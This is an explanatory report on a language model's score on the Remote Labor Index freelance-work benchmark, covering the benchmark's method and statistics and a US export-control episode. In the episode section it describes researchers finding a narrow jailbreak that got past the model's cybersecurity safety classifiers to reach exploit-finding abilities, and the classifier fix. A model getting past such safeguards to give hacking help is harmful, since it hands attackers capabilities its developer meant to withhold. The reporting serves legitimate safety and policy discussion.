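# Claude Fable 5's score of 16.1% on the Remote Labor Index

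## What is the Remote Labor Index, and what is Fable 5?

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) is a test of how well AI systems can do paid freelance work from start to finish. It has 240 real projects, including product animations, floor plans, logos, web games and data dashboards, and each comes with a human professional's finished work. An AI system receives the client's instructions and files and produces its own version. Human evaluators decide whether a paying client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization, and Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with data and evaluations, published the index in October 2025.

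Claude Fable 5 is a large language model that the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that it completed 15.8% of the projects, while the next best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, completed 8.3%. Fable 5's score was a record, but a later Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, has since scored 21.25% on the leaderboard of Scale Labs, the part of Scale AI that runs the human evaluations.

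The Remote Labor Index was created to measure how much of AI models' fast progress on benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) would turn into work that someone would pay for, which existing tests didn't show. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the test, notes that most benchmarks for AI agents cover software engineering, web browsing or basic computer use. An agent is an AI model that works through a task over many steps, using software tools. Remote freelance work is far more varied, so the team collected its material from freelancers.

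### Where the projects come from

Upwork, an online marketplace for hiring freelancers, sorts work into 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues started from that list and removed whatever a standardized test could not handle. They excluded local photography because it requires physical presence, tutoring and customer service because they require interacting with the client, project management because it requires a team, and search engine optimization because its results take time to appear. They also excluded work that evaluators could not open in a web browser, such as desktop applications. The paper's main text gives the number of remaining categories as 43, but an appendix gives 45.

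The team left out content writing and related categories for a different reason. AI could already do many of those projects, so including them would have yielded little information. That makes sense for a test meant to track progress on hard work, but it means the index omits some of the remote work that AI was already good at.

For the remaining categories, the team posted jobs on Upwork and hired 358 freelancers with verified accounts. On average, they had worked 2,341 hours over 89 jobs on the platform and earned $23,364. Most of them sold samples of past work, for $15 to $200 a project and $41 on average. Together they supplied 550 candidate projects. After filtering, the index held 240 projects in 23 of the 64 categories. By the paper's count, 207 came from the Upwork job posts, 33 from people whose work the team had found elsewhere online, and 7 from rarer kinds of work outside the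 Upwork list. Those numbers add up to 247, so a last round of cleaning presumably removed seven.

Cleaning meant asking freelancers for missing files, blurring clients' faces and swapping real company names and logos for invented ones. The team also checked that the professional's work really did fulfill the brief. Each project then had the same three components:

- a brief, which describes the work and lists the files the client expects;
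- the input files, such as photographs, sketches, audio or data;
- the reference deliverable, meaning the professional's finished files, against which evaluators judge the AI's.

One project in the public part of the Remote Labor Index requires five short animations promoting new earbuds, along with the 3D models used in them, all made from a few pictures of the earbuds and their case. The freelancer reported 60 hours of work. Another project, a custom arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for a given list of instruments, took 30 hours. Brand and Burnham (2026) cite both projects in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI. They attribute the index's heavy emphasis on multimedia to the rule that evaluators must be able to see or hear the result. Video, 3D modeling, graphic design, audio and architecture are among the largest categories, whereas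 comparable tests of office work mostly require text, spreadsheets and slides. Language models were weaker at multimedia work than at office work, which is part of why scores on the index started so low.

### Hours, prices and the private set

The median project took its professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects, the longest of which took 450 hours, raise the mean time to 28.9 hours. The professionals reported these figures themselves, and only 84% of the projects have a recorded time. Two findings still support the figures. Longer projects tend to cost more (the correlation is 0.785 on logarithmic scales), and the average time matches that of 275 completed jobs Mazeika and colleagues sampled from 60 Upwork freelancers.

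The index has a total value of $143,991. The paper gives a mean price of $632.60, rather than the $600 or so that 240 projects would imply, because only 95% of the projects, or about 228, have prices. Dividing the total by 228 gives about $632. The team drops unpriced projects from any calculation that needs a price, so an agent that completes one of these dozen projects gains nothing in the dollar totals. A single large project can also change those totals substantially, since the most expensive one, at $22,500, makes up nearly a sixth of the index's value.

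The team has released 10 of the projects, along with the evaluation software, so that outsiders can see what the work looks like. Keeping the other 230 private matters because developers train models on text and files from the internet, and a model that had seen the answers would score too high. The ten public projects appear to count toward official scores, although Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the leaderboard page, describes the 230 private projects as the basis of all of them. Opus 4.8's listed score of 8.33% matches 20 projects out of 240, and no whole number of projects out of 230 gives that percentage.

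### How evaluators judge a project

The agent starts with the brief, the input files and a list of the file formats the evaluation software can display. In the launch tests, it also had instructions not to ask questions. It works alone and hands over a folder of finished files.

An evaluator reads the brief, looks over the input files and opens the reference deliverable to see what the original client got for the money. The evaluator then opens the AI's deliverable in the same web-based viewer, which can show dozens of formats, from spreadsheets to architectural models, and compares the two. What matters is whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's files as the commissioned work, whatever the evaluator's own taste. The answer takes the form of a score with a written justification:

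- **1:** the AI's deliverable satisfies the brief less well than the reference, or its quality is so much lower that a reasonable client would reject it.
- **2:** it satisfies the brief as well as the reference, and a reasonable client would accept it.
- **3:** it meets the standard for a 2 and is better overall than the reference.

A rating of 2 or 3 counts as success. Three evaluators judge independently, and the majority decides. There is no partial credit, so a submission with four good animations and one broken one can earn the same score as one with no files.

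Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project, but replaced them with a single overall judgment. The checklists worked badly for projects like design, where a deliverable can satisfy every item and still look amateurish. Evaluators had a soft limit of 20 minutes and took 11.4 on average, partly because their training told them to stop as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable. The training also told them to forgive small faults or gaps in the AI's work if the professional's own work had similar ones.

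Evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because almost every deliverable at launch failed. Two people who each passed 2.5% of the deliverables at random would agree about 95% of the time. The team's audits are better evidence. They rechecked every deliverable that evaluators had rated as good as the professional's, which protects the score against undeserved passes. To look for undeserved failures, two team members rejudged 50 randomly chosen projects and found none. With a sample that small, the true rate of undeserved failures could still be as high as 5.8%, more than twice the best score at the time.

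### Four ways to keep score

Fable 5's score is its **automation rate**, the index's headline figure. This is the share of projects where human evaluators judge the AI's deliverable to be at least as good as the reference deliverable.

Early agents failed almost every project, so the automation rate was of little use for comparing them. The team therefore added an **Elo score**, a type of rating also used in chess. Evaluators compare two AI deliverables for the same project and choose the one that comes closer to completing it. If both succeed, they choose the one with the better overall quality. A statistical model turns many of these comparisons into one number per agent, on a scale where the human professionals score 1,000 and a 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1. Evaluators agreed less often on these comparisons, at 56.9% compared with 33% expected by chance, but only 5.9% were outright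 contradictions, in which two evaluators preferred different deliverables.

**Dollars earned** is the total that the human professionals charged for the projects an agent completed. Unlike the automation rate, it gives more weight to success on expensive projects.

The fourth metric, **cost savings**, brings in what the AI itself costs to run. Mazeika and colleagues call it "autoflation" and treat the index as a basket of goods whose price falls as AI takes over parts of it:

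autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest successful way to do each project ÷ sum of the human prices)

If no AI completes a project, autoflation uses the human price. Scale Labs defines cost savings differently, as the average percentage one agent saves per project, counting each failure as zero. The two measures can give very different results, so any savings figure for the index needs to be given with its definition. Suppose one project costs $100 and another $900, and an agent completes only the $100 project, for $10. The total cost falls from $1,000 to $910, so autoflation is 9%. The agent saves 90% on one project and nothing on the other, so the average saving is 45%.

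### The first results, October 2025

At launch the best agent was Manus, a commercial product that bundles a model with its own tools. It completed 2.5% of the projects, or six out of 240.

| Agent | Developer | Automation rate | Elo (human = 1,000) | Dollars earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | Butterfly Effect | 2.5% | 509 | $1,720 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 2.1% | 468 | $858 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 2.1% | 441 | $1,280 |
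| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 1.7% | 436 | $1,180 |
| ChatGPT agent | OpenAI | 1.3% | 454 | $520 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 0.8% | 411 | $210 |

The automation rates are very close. Each project counts for about 0.4 percentage points, so first and last place were only four projects apart. Elo ratings separate the agents slightly more and change their order, placing ChatGPT agent third although it completed only three projects. Manus's rating of 509 implies that it would lose to the human professional in roughly 17 of 18 comparisons.

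In the dollar column, Manus's $1,720 is 1.2% of the total value, about half its automation rate, because the six projects it completed were cheap, averaging under $300 each. Scale AI concluded in its launch announcement that the data did not support the fear of imminent, widespread automation, and that agents were more likely to help human workers in the near term. That was a fair reading of late 2025, when most of the agents' deliverables were incomplete or fell short of professional quality, but it soon became outdated.

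### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and presented it as more capable than any model it had previously made generally available, with the largest lead on long and complex tasks. Three days later, a US government order led the company to take the model offline until July 1 (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

Anthropic released Fable 5 on the same day as Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the release, describes them as two configurations of one model, with identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Fable 5 was the version for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and at launch Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners, mainly for defending software against cyberattacks.

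Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of one. The model reads input tokens and writes output tokens. Opus 4.8, the most capable model Anthropic had offered the public until then, costs half as much, with a list price of $5 and $25. The difference adds up on freelance projects, where an agent may spend hours reading files, writing code and checking its own work.

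To take on such a project, a language model needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, files and instructions. Claude Code, Anthropic's program for software developers, is one example. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that any test of an agent tests the model and the scaffold together, so the same model can score differently on the index in another scaffold. At launch, GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the projects when it worked through typed commands and 0.8% when it could also operate a graphical desktop.

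The safeguards that set Fable 5 apart from Mythos 5 are mostly safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests to a model, or its answers, when they look dangerous. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor's model, and work on building frontier language models. When a classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 can answer it instead, which is called fallback. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that in the rest Fable 5 performed essentially as well as Mythos 5.

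In Anthropic's own apps, the fallback is automatic and the user sees a notice. Developers who use the model through Anthropic's main programming interface get no fallback by default. A blocked request returns a reason for the refusal, and Opus 4.8 takes over only if the developer has set up the fallback.

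## What exactly did Fable 5 score, and why are there two figures?

Fable 5 completed 38 of the 240 projects, or 15.8%. The better-known figure of 16.1% comes from the Center for AI Safety's first published result, which covered only 218 projects because US government restrictions had cut off access to the model before the test was finished. After evaluators scored the other 22, the number of completed projects rose but the percentage fell slightly.

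### When the Center published the score

The index was most likely updated with Fable 5's score on July 1, 2026, the day the model came back online. That date comes from DoNews' *Claude Fable 5远程劳动自动化率达16.1%创纪录* (2026), a short item on a Chinese technology news site. The item appeared on July 3 with a notice that an AI model had written it, so it is weak evidence by itself, but other reports are consistent with it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, a newsletter on AI research dated July 6, called the result a July update. The Center for AI Safety also covered the score in its own newsletter, *AISN #76*, which its *Archive* lists under July 6.

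July 1 remains the better date for the score's publication, though some summaries say the Center for AI Safety had confirmed it before June 30. The evaluation may have been finished by then. Fable 5 must have attempted the 218 projects by June 12, when Anthropic took it offline, so evaluators had more than two weeks to judge the files before the end of the month. The Center's post also says the rise since the index's launch took under eight months. The index launched at the end of October 2025, so eight months had just passed by July 1, and the Center may have written the post in late June.

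### From 218 projects to 240

The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported the first version's caveat about the missing projects. Fable 5 had succeeded on 16.1% of the 218 scored projects. If it had failed the other 22, its automation rate would have been 14.6%, still higher than any other model's.

These percentages are enough to work out the number of successes. Out of 218 projects, 34 successes would give 15.6% and 36 would give 16.5%, so the number must be 35. The three published figures then follow:

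- 35 ÷ 218 = 16.1%, the first score;
- 35 ÷ 240 = 14.6%, the worst case;
- 38 ÷ 240 = 15.8%, the score on the full index.

In the best case, Fable 5 would have completed all 22 missing projects and scored 57 out of 240, or 23.8%. The change would probably have been much smaller, though. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report by a Chinese AI news outlet, the Center had found that the missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty. At its success rate on the other projects, Fable 5 would have completed three or four of the 22.

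Fable 5 apparently completed three of the other 22 attempts, or 13.6%. Only 38 successes out of 240 would round to 15.8%, and subtracting the original 35 leaves three. This assumes that the evaluators did not change any earlier decisions. If they had withdrawn one of the 35 passes, there would have to be four new ones.

Scale Labs lists the score as 15.80, but 38 out of 240 projects is 15.83%. Every other score on its leaderboard matches a whole number of projects to the second decimal, including 8.33 for Opus 4.8 (20 projects) and 6.25 for GPT-5.5 (15 projects). Scale Labs probably took a figure already rounded to 15.8 and added a zero.

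The Center seems to have replaced the first figure sometime after July 12, since 新智元 still reported 16.1% and 218 projects that day. The old figure still appears in the Center's newsletter, in press reports and on the website Human Progress, which reprinted the opening of the original post. The choice between the two figures makes little practical difference, because they are about 0.2 percentage points apart and a single project changes the score by 0.4. But 15.8% is the right figure for comparisons with other models, including later ones such as Opus 5.5, because it covers the whole index.

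### How firm is the lead?

Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects as Opus 4.8 and about two and a half times as many as GPT-5.5. These totals are still small, and luck could have affected them. A different set of freelance projects might have suited Fable 5 less well. An agent can also succeed at a project on one attempt and fail on another, so a second run on the same set could give a different total.

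A common way to express such uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval. Roughly, this is the range of underlying success rates that fit the observed result. The version known as the Wilson interval works better than the simplest textbook formula when percentages are low. For a success rate *p* on *n* projects, it is:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *n* is 240 and *z* is 1.96, the value for 95% confidence. The table below applies the formula to the three new results and to the previous leader, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Cowork scaffold. The project counts and intervals are calculated from the published percentages.

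| Model | Projects completed | Automation rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% | 11.8–21.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.3% | 5.5–12.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.3% | 3.8–10.1% |
| Opus 4.6 (Claude Cowork) | 10 | 4.2% | 2.3–7.5% |

Scale Labs does not use such intervals and notes on its leaderboard that the automation rate has none. This is defensible because the index is a fixed set of 240 projects and Fable 5 attempted all of them, so 15.8% is its result on the index, not an estimate from a sample of it. The interval estimates how well Fable 5 would do on other projects of the same kind, collected in the same way. Its success rate on those could plausibly be as low as 12% or as high as 21%.

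Repeated runs on the same 240 projects should vary less than that. If each project has its own probability *pᵢ* of success on a new run, the variance of the number of successes is the sum of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) over all projects. For a given average success rate, this sum is largest when every project has the same probability, as the formula above assumes. In reality, some projects are far beyond the model and others are easy for it, and these add almost nothing to the variance because their outcomes rarely change.

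The intervals for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 overlap slightly, between 11.8% and 12.5%, but this doesn't justify concluding that the two models might be equally good. Two results can differ by more than chance would explain even when their intervals overlap, and separate intervals don't account for both models having attempted the same projects.

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, takes this into account. It sets aside the projects on which both models succeeded or both failed, since these favor neither. Let *b* be the number of projects that only Fable 5 completed and *c* the number that only Opus 4.8 completed. The test statistic is:

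(*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*)

If the models were equally good, *b* and *c* would usually be close together, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

The published totals don't show which projects each model completed, so they give only a minimum for the statistic. Any project that both models completed adds one to each total, so the difference between *b* and *c* is always 38 − 20 = 18. Their sum is at most 58, which it reaches if the models completed none of the same projects. The statistic is therefore at least 18² ÷ 58, or about 5.6. Equally good models would produce a value that high about 2% of the time.

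The true value of the statistic is probably higher, because two models from the same company are likely to succeed on many of the same projects, which makes the sum smaller. If Fable 5 completed everything that Opus 4.8 did, then *b* is 18, *c* is zero and the statistic is 18, which would occur by chance far less than once in a thousand times. Even with the worst-case count of 35 successes, the minimum would have been 15² ÷ 55, or 4.1, just above the usual threshold.

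Chance alone therefore probably doesn't explain the lead, but the size of the lead is less certain. Fable 5 completed 1.9 times as many projects as Opus 4.8. Treating the two scores as independent gives a 95% interval for that ratio of about 1.1 to 3.2, so on another set of projects the advantage could be much smaller than double, or larger. The test also cannot separate the model's ability from the effect of its budget, because the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project and the other two models $50.

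The order of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 is much less certain, because Opus 4.8 completed only five more projects. The evidence for its lead would be strongest if it completed all 15 of GPT-5.5's projects and five others. Even then, a five-to-nothing split in either direction would occur by chance about 6% of the time, as often as five coin tosses all land on the same side. Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 is the clearest of the three differences, with a McNemar statistic of at least 23² ÷ 53, or about 10.

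### Projects completed and money earned

Because the automation rate ignores price, the share of projects an agent completes can be very different from its share of the money clients paid for them. By Scale AI's count, Manus's share of the money in 2025 was only about half its share of the projects. Futurism's *We Have WFH at Home*, a news report on the launch, put Manus's earnings at $1,810 rather than $1,720, which raises its share of the money only from 1.2% to 1.3%. Futurism also mixed the two measures when it wrote that no agent could do more than 3% of the work. That percentage is a share of projects, and the dollar figure implies a smaller share. The two measures can also rank agents differently. In the same tests, Grok 4 completed one more project than GPT-5 but earned less.

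For Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety's post gives only the automation rate, which it calls the primary metric. Scale Labs' leaderboard page defines dollars earned and Elo, but its results table also lists only automation rates. Fable 5's share of the money is therefore unknown. If its 38 projects had each cost the median price of $200, they would be worth $7,600, or 5.3% of the value of all the index's projects. At the mean price of $632.60, they would be worth about $24,000, or 16.7%. The most expensive project alone makes up 15.6% of the total, so Fable 5's share depends heavily on whether it completed that project.

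There is some reason to think that the projects Fable 5 completed cost more than those Manus completed. The Center for AI Safety found that models' success rates did not fall on projects that took the professionals longer, and longer projects in the index tend to cost more. But this is a general tendency, and confirming it for Fable 5 would require a list of the completed projects and their prices.

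The headline of 新智元's report described Fable 5's ability to earn money as 2.5 times that of GPT-5.5. That number comes from dividing 16.1% by 6.3%, so it compares how many projects the models completed. Their earnings could differ by much more or much less.

Fable 5 also has no Elo score. A score would have helped to show whether its work on the 202 projects it failed was better than the failed work of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and how far it fell short of the professionals' standard.

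## Why was Fable 5 taken offline in June 2026, and how did it return?

Anthropic took Fable 5 offline on June 12, 2026, three days after its release, because the US government had put it under export controls, which legally limit who may receive a technology. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way to bypass its cybersecurity safeguards, and the government feared that foreign intelligence services could gain access to its hacking abilities. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier and agreed to work more closely with the government. Fable 5 returned on July 1, too late for its first Remote Labor Index score to include 22 of the projects.

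### Before the release

Officials were already uneasy about Anthropic's Mythos models, whose abilities Fable 5 shares. The company had introduced the first one in April and offered it only to selected organizations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through a program called Project Glasswing, these organizations would use the model to fix flaws in their own systems before attackers found them.

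*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), a reconstruction for Fortune, describes how the program's growth strained relations with the government. The program began with 12 partners and soon added about 40 more US software companies. The administration then approved a list of 111 organizations, many of them abroad, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 others. One addition was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China, according to Washington Post reporting cited in the article. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked.

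On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order called for a voluntary arrangement in which developers could give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Anthropic had already spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute.

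Accounts differ on how far the government agreed to the release. Anthropic said it had explicit approval to deploy the model, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). In Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a person close to the company said only that the government had not objected in several conversations.

### The directive of June 12

Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised his researchers' finding with White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else, and then spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. But a person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that the administration had asked the company for feedback. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, declined to give details.

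Senior officials met the next morning and then held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The two sides describe the calls differently. A senior White House official told Politico that the administration had begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate and had used export controls only as a last resort. A person close to Anthropic said that the administration had neither begged nor asked, but had given the company 90 minutes to take the models down and no details of the threat.

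Part of the disagreement is about what Amodei turned down. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks said Amodei had refused to either fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Both could be partly right if Amodei was willing to work on a fix but not to take the model offline in the meantime.

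The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed the directive, which required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. US export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export (a "deemed export"). The directive therefore covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic.

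The directive left Americans free to use both models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. They were offline by 10 pm. Opus 4.8 and the company's other models stayed available.

### The government's case

Commerce did not publish the letter, but Reuters saw a copy. Freifeld of Reuters reported on June 15 that Lutnick warned in the letter of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models.

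Only the safeguards separate Fable 5's users from Mythos 5's hacking abilities. If they fail badly enough, anyone with an account can use a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened Mythos 5's full cyber abilities. A White House official told Politico that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had proof. The administration left other companies' models alone because, an official said, none exceeded Mythos's level of capability.

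The White House may also have acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) attributes this to a person familiar with the matter, who did not identify the group or explain how it gained access. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the bypass and the controls.

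Officials also complained about Anthropic's attitude. One person familiar with the government's thinking told Politico that the company could have avoided the controls if it had taken the problem seriously and moved to fix it or pause access. Sacks accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of the safety it had always called its top priority. A company's attitude doesn't show how dangerous a bypass is, but it matters to a government that has to rely on the company to fix it, and it helps explain why officials moved so fast.

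Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, gave a House committee a more formal account in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. When asked whether the bureau had done that analysis itself, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department, which tests AI models.

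### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow, meaning that it unlocked a specific behavior, whereas a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. In its June 12 statement, the company said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 and that probably no developer could prevent every narrow one. It argued that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, companies would have to stop releasing new models. Herrera and Nolan found many AI security experts who agreed that all current models are vulnerable to some form of jailbreak and that no complete fix exists.

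The company also argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It gave more detailed evidence on June 30, when it reported testing other models on the material in Amazon's report. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The June 12 statement had mentioned only that Fable 5 found minor, previously known flaws, which made the finding sound slightly less serious than it was.

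These tests are good evidence about the flaws in Amazon's report, but they don't fully answer the government's concern. Anthropic was judging what the bypass had released, while officials were worried about everything the safeguards were meant to block. A method that produced harmless results in one demonstration might produce worse ones for a skilled attacker. Outsiders can't determine whether it could without Amazon's report and whatever else the government had.

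The public evidence mostly favors Anthropic. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. The officials' claim that the workaround opened all of Mythos 5's cyber abilities is hard to reconcile with the eventual fix, a classifier aimed at the behavior in Amazon's report. Kessler named CAISI when asked who had analyzed the risk, but according to Anthropic, the center's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

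Anthropic also objected to the procedure. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent, fair and clear process that is set out in law and based on technical facts. It said the June 12 letter did not meet that standard and gave no specific details of the security concern.

### Was the order legal?

Lawyers also had doubts about the order. The Commerce Department had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a license for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but it had never used one so broadly.

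The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains what was new about these export controls. Fable 5's users send requests to Anthropic's computers and get answers back, without receiving a copy of the model. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that such remote access to software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, yet it required a license for foreigners of every nationality.

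An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority. On June 18, four members of Congress from both parties sent Lutnick 12 questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Liccardo, Obernolte and colleagues, 2026). They asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process for controlling emerging technologies, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted. Kessler later confirmed to the House committee that there had been no interagency review and said that an is-informed letter did not require one.

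Some critics objected to the policy whatever its legal basis. *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the British policy institute Chatham House, argues that blocking a model around its release does not slow the development of more powerful ones. It also points out that the ban shut out allied governments' AI safety institutes, whose evidence would be useful in a crisis. The European Union had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos and lost it within days.

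### How access came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, and they met Commerce Department officials on Monday, June 15. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. The government reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which Anthropic considered impossible. By Thursday, Politico was reporting that the two sides were working on a deal that would include a joint method for judging how dangerous future jailbreaks were.

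Mythos 5 came back first. In a June 26 letter, Lutnick wrote that the talks had brought significant progress. He dropped the license requirement for Anthropic's foreign staff and for approved American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure, including their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

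Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, despite having fewer safeguards, because the government was deciding who could use each model and could approve a short list of known organizations much more easily than the general public. The bypass also mattered less for Mythos 5, since its users already had the abilities that Fable 5's safeguards were meant to block.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's apps and developer platform the next day, and to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services later.

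### The new classifier

Anthropic's main technical change was a new safety classifier, which it developed with the government and trained to recognize the behavior in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies only to this technique, not to jailbreaks in general.

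The drawback is more false alarms. Even at launch, Anthropic had set Fable 5's classifiers to allow only requests that looked clearly safe, so they blocked many that were probably harmless. Anthropic calls this extra blocking a safety margin and had made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A small bypass may therefore let through only harmless requests within the margin, and Anthropic says the bypass Amazon found was of this kind.

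Ordinary programming also involves looking for mistakes in code, so blocking that behavior as well meant flagging more legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. It said it would reduce these errors over time. Flagged requests fall back to Opus 4.8, so users who pay for Fable 5 sometimes get the weaker model for everyday work.

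### A scale for bypasses, and promises to the government

The dispute had shown that companies and officials had no common way to say how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its proposal scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what other available tools can do.
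- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little skill and effort it takes to turn it into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone else could find or obtain it.

By Anthropic's account, weaker models could do the same things, so Amazon's finding would score low on capability gain. Such a scale might have given the two sides something more definite to argue about on June 12, but it might not have produced agreement, because they also disagreed about how much the bypass could unlock.

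Anthropic also made several commitments to the government. It will give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. It will quickly report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continues testing that the company had done with the government for nearly two years.

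Lutnick's June 30 letter describes Anthropic's commitments in more general terms. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that the company agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models and to inform it of malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to require a license again if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing the requirement and does not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal. Commerce could therefore bring the controls back as suddenly as it first imposed them.

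### What "re-authorization" meant

The government lifted the export controls on Fable 5 but did not certify the model for freelance work, though headlines that call it "re-authorized" next to its Remote Labor Index score can suggest otherwise. The license requirement began with the controls on June 12. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's announcement that those controls "are withdrawn" and that exporting or transferring the models no longer requires a license.

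Lutnick's wording probably added to the confusion. In the same announcement, he wrote that Commerce had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5." That review covered security, chiefly the risk of the models reaching foreign military intelligence and the strength of the safeguards. It did not assess whether Fable 5 could draw a floor plan or animate a product well enough for a paying client, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI tested separately. Businesses in the United States need no federal approval to use an AI model for such work. The executive order of June 2 expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models, as Spencer Fane notes.

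## How was Fable 5 tested, and how much of the gain came from the set-up?

Fable 5 had a much better set-up than the agents of 2025. It had professional software, up to a day for each project and a second agent that criticized its drafts. Opus 4.8 had nearly the same set-up and completed about half as many projects, so most of Fable 5's lead over it probably comes from the model. The larger rise since Opus 4.6, which had held the record at 4.2%, is harder to explain because both the model and the set-up changed.

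### The working environment

The Center for AI Safety now runs each company's models in what it considers the strongest widely used scaffold for them. It runs Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex CLI, two similar programs that software developers use mostly by typing commands.

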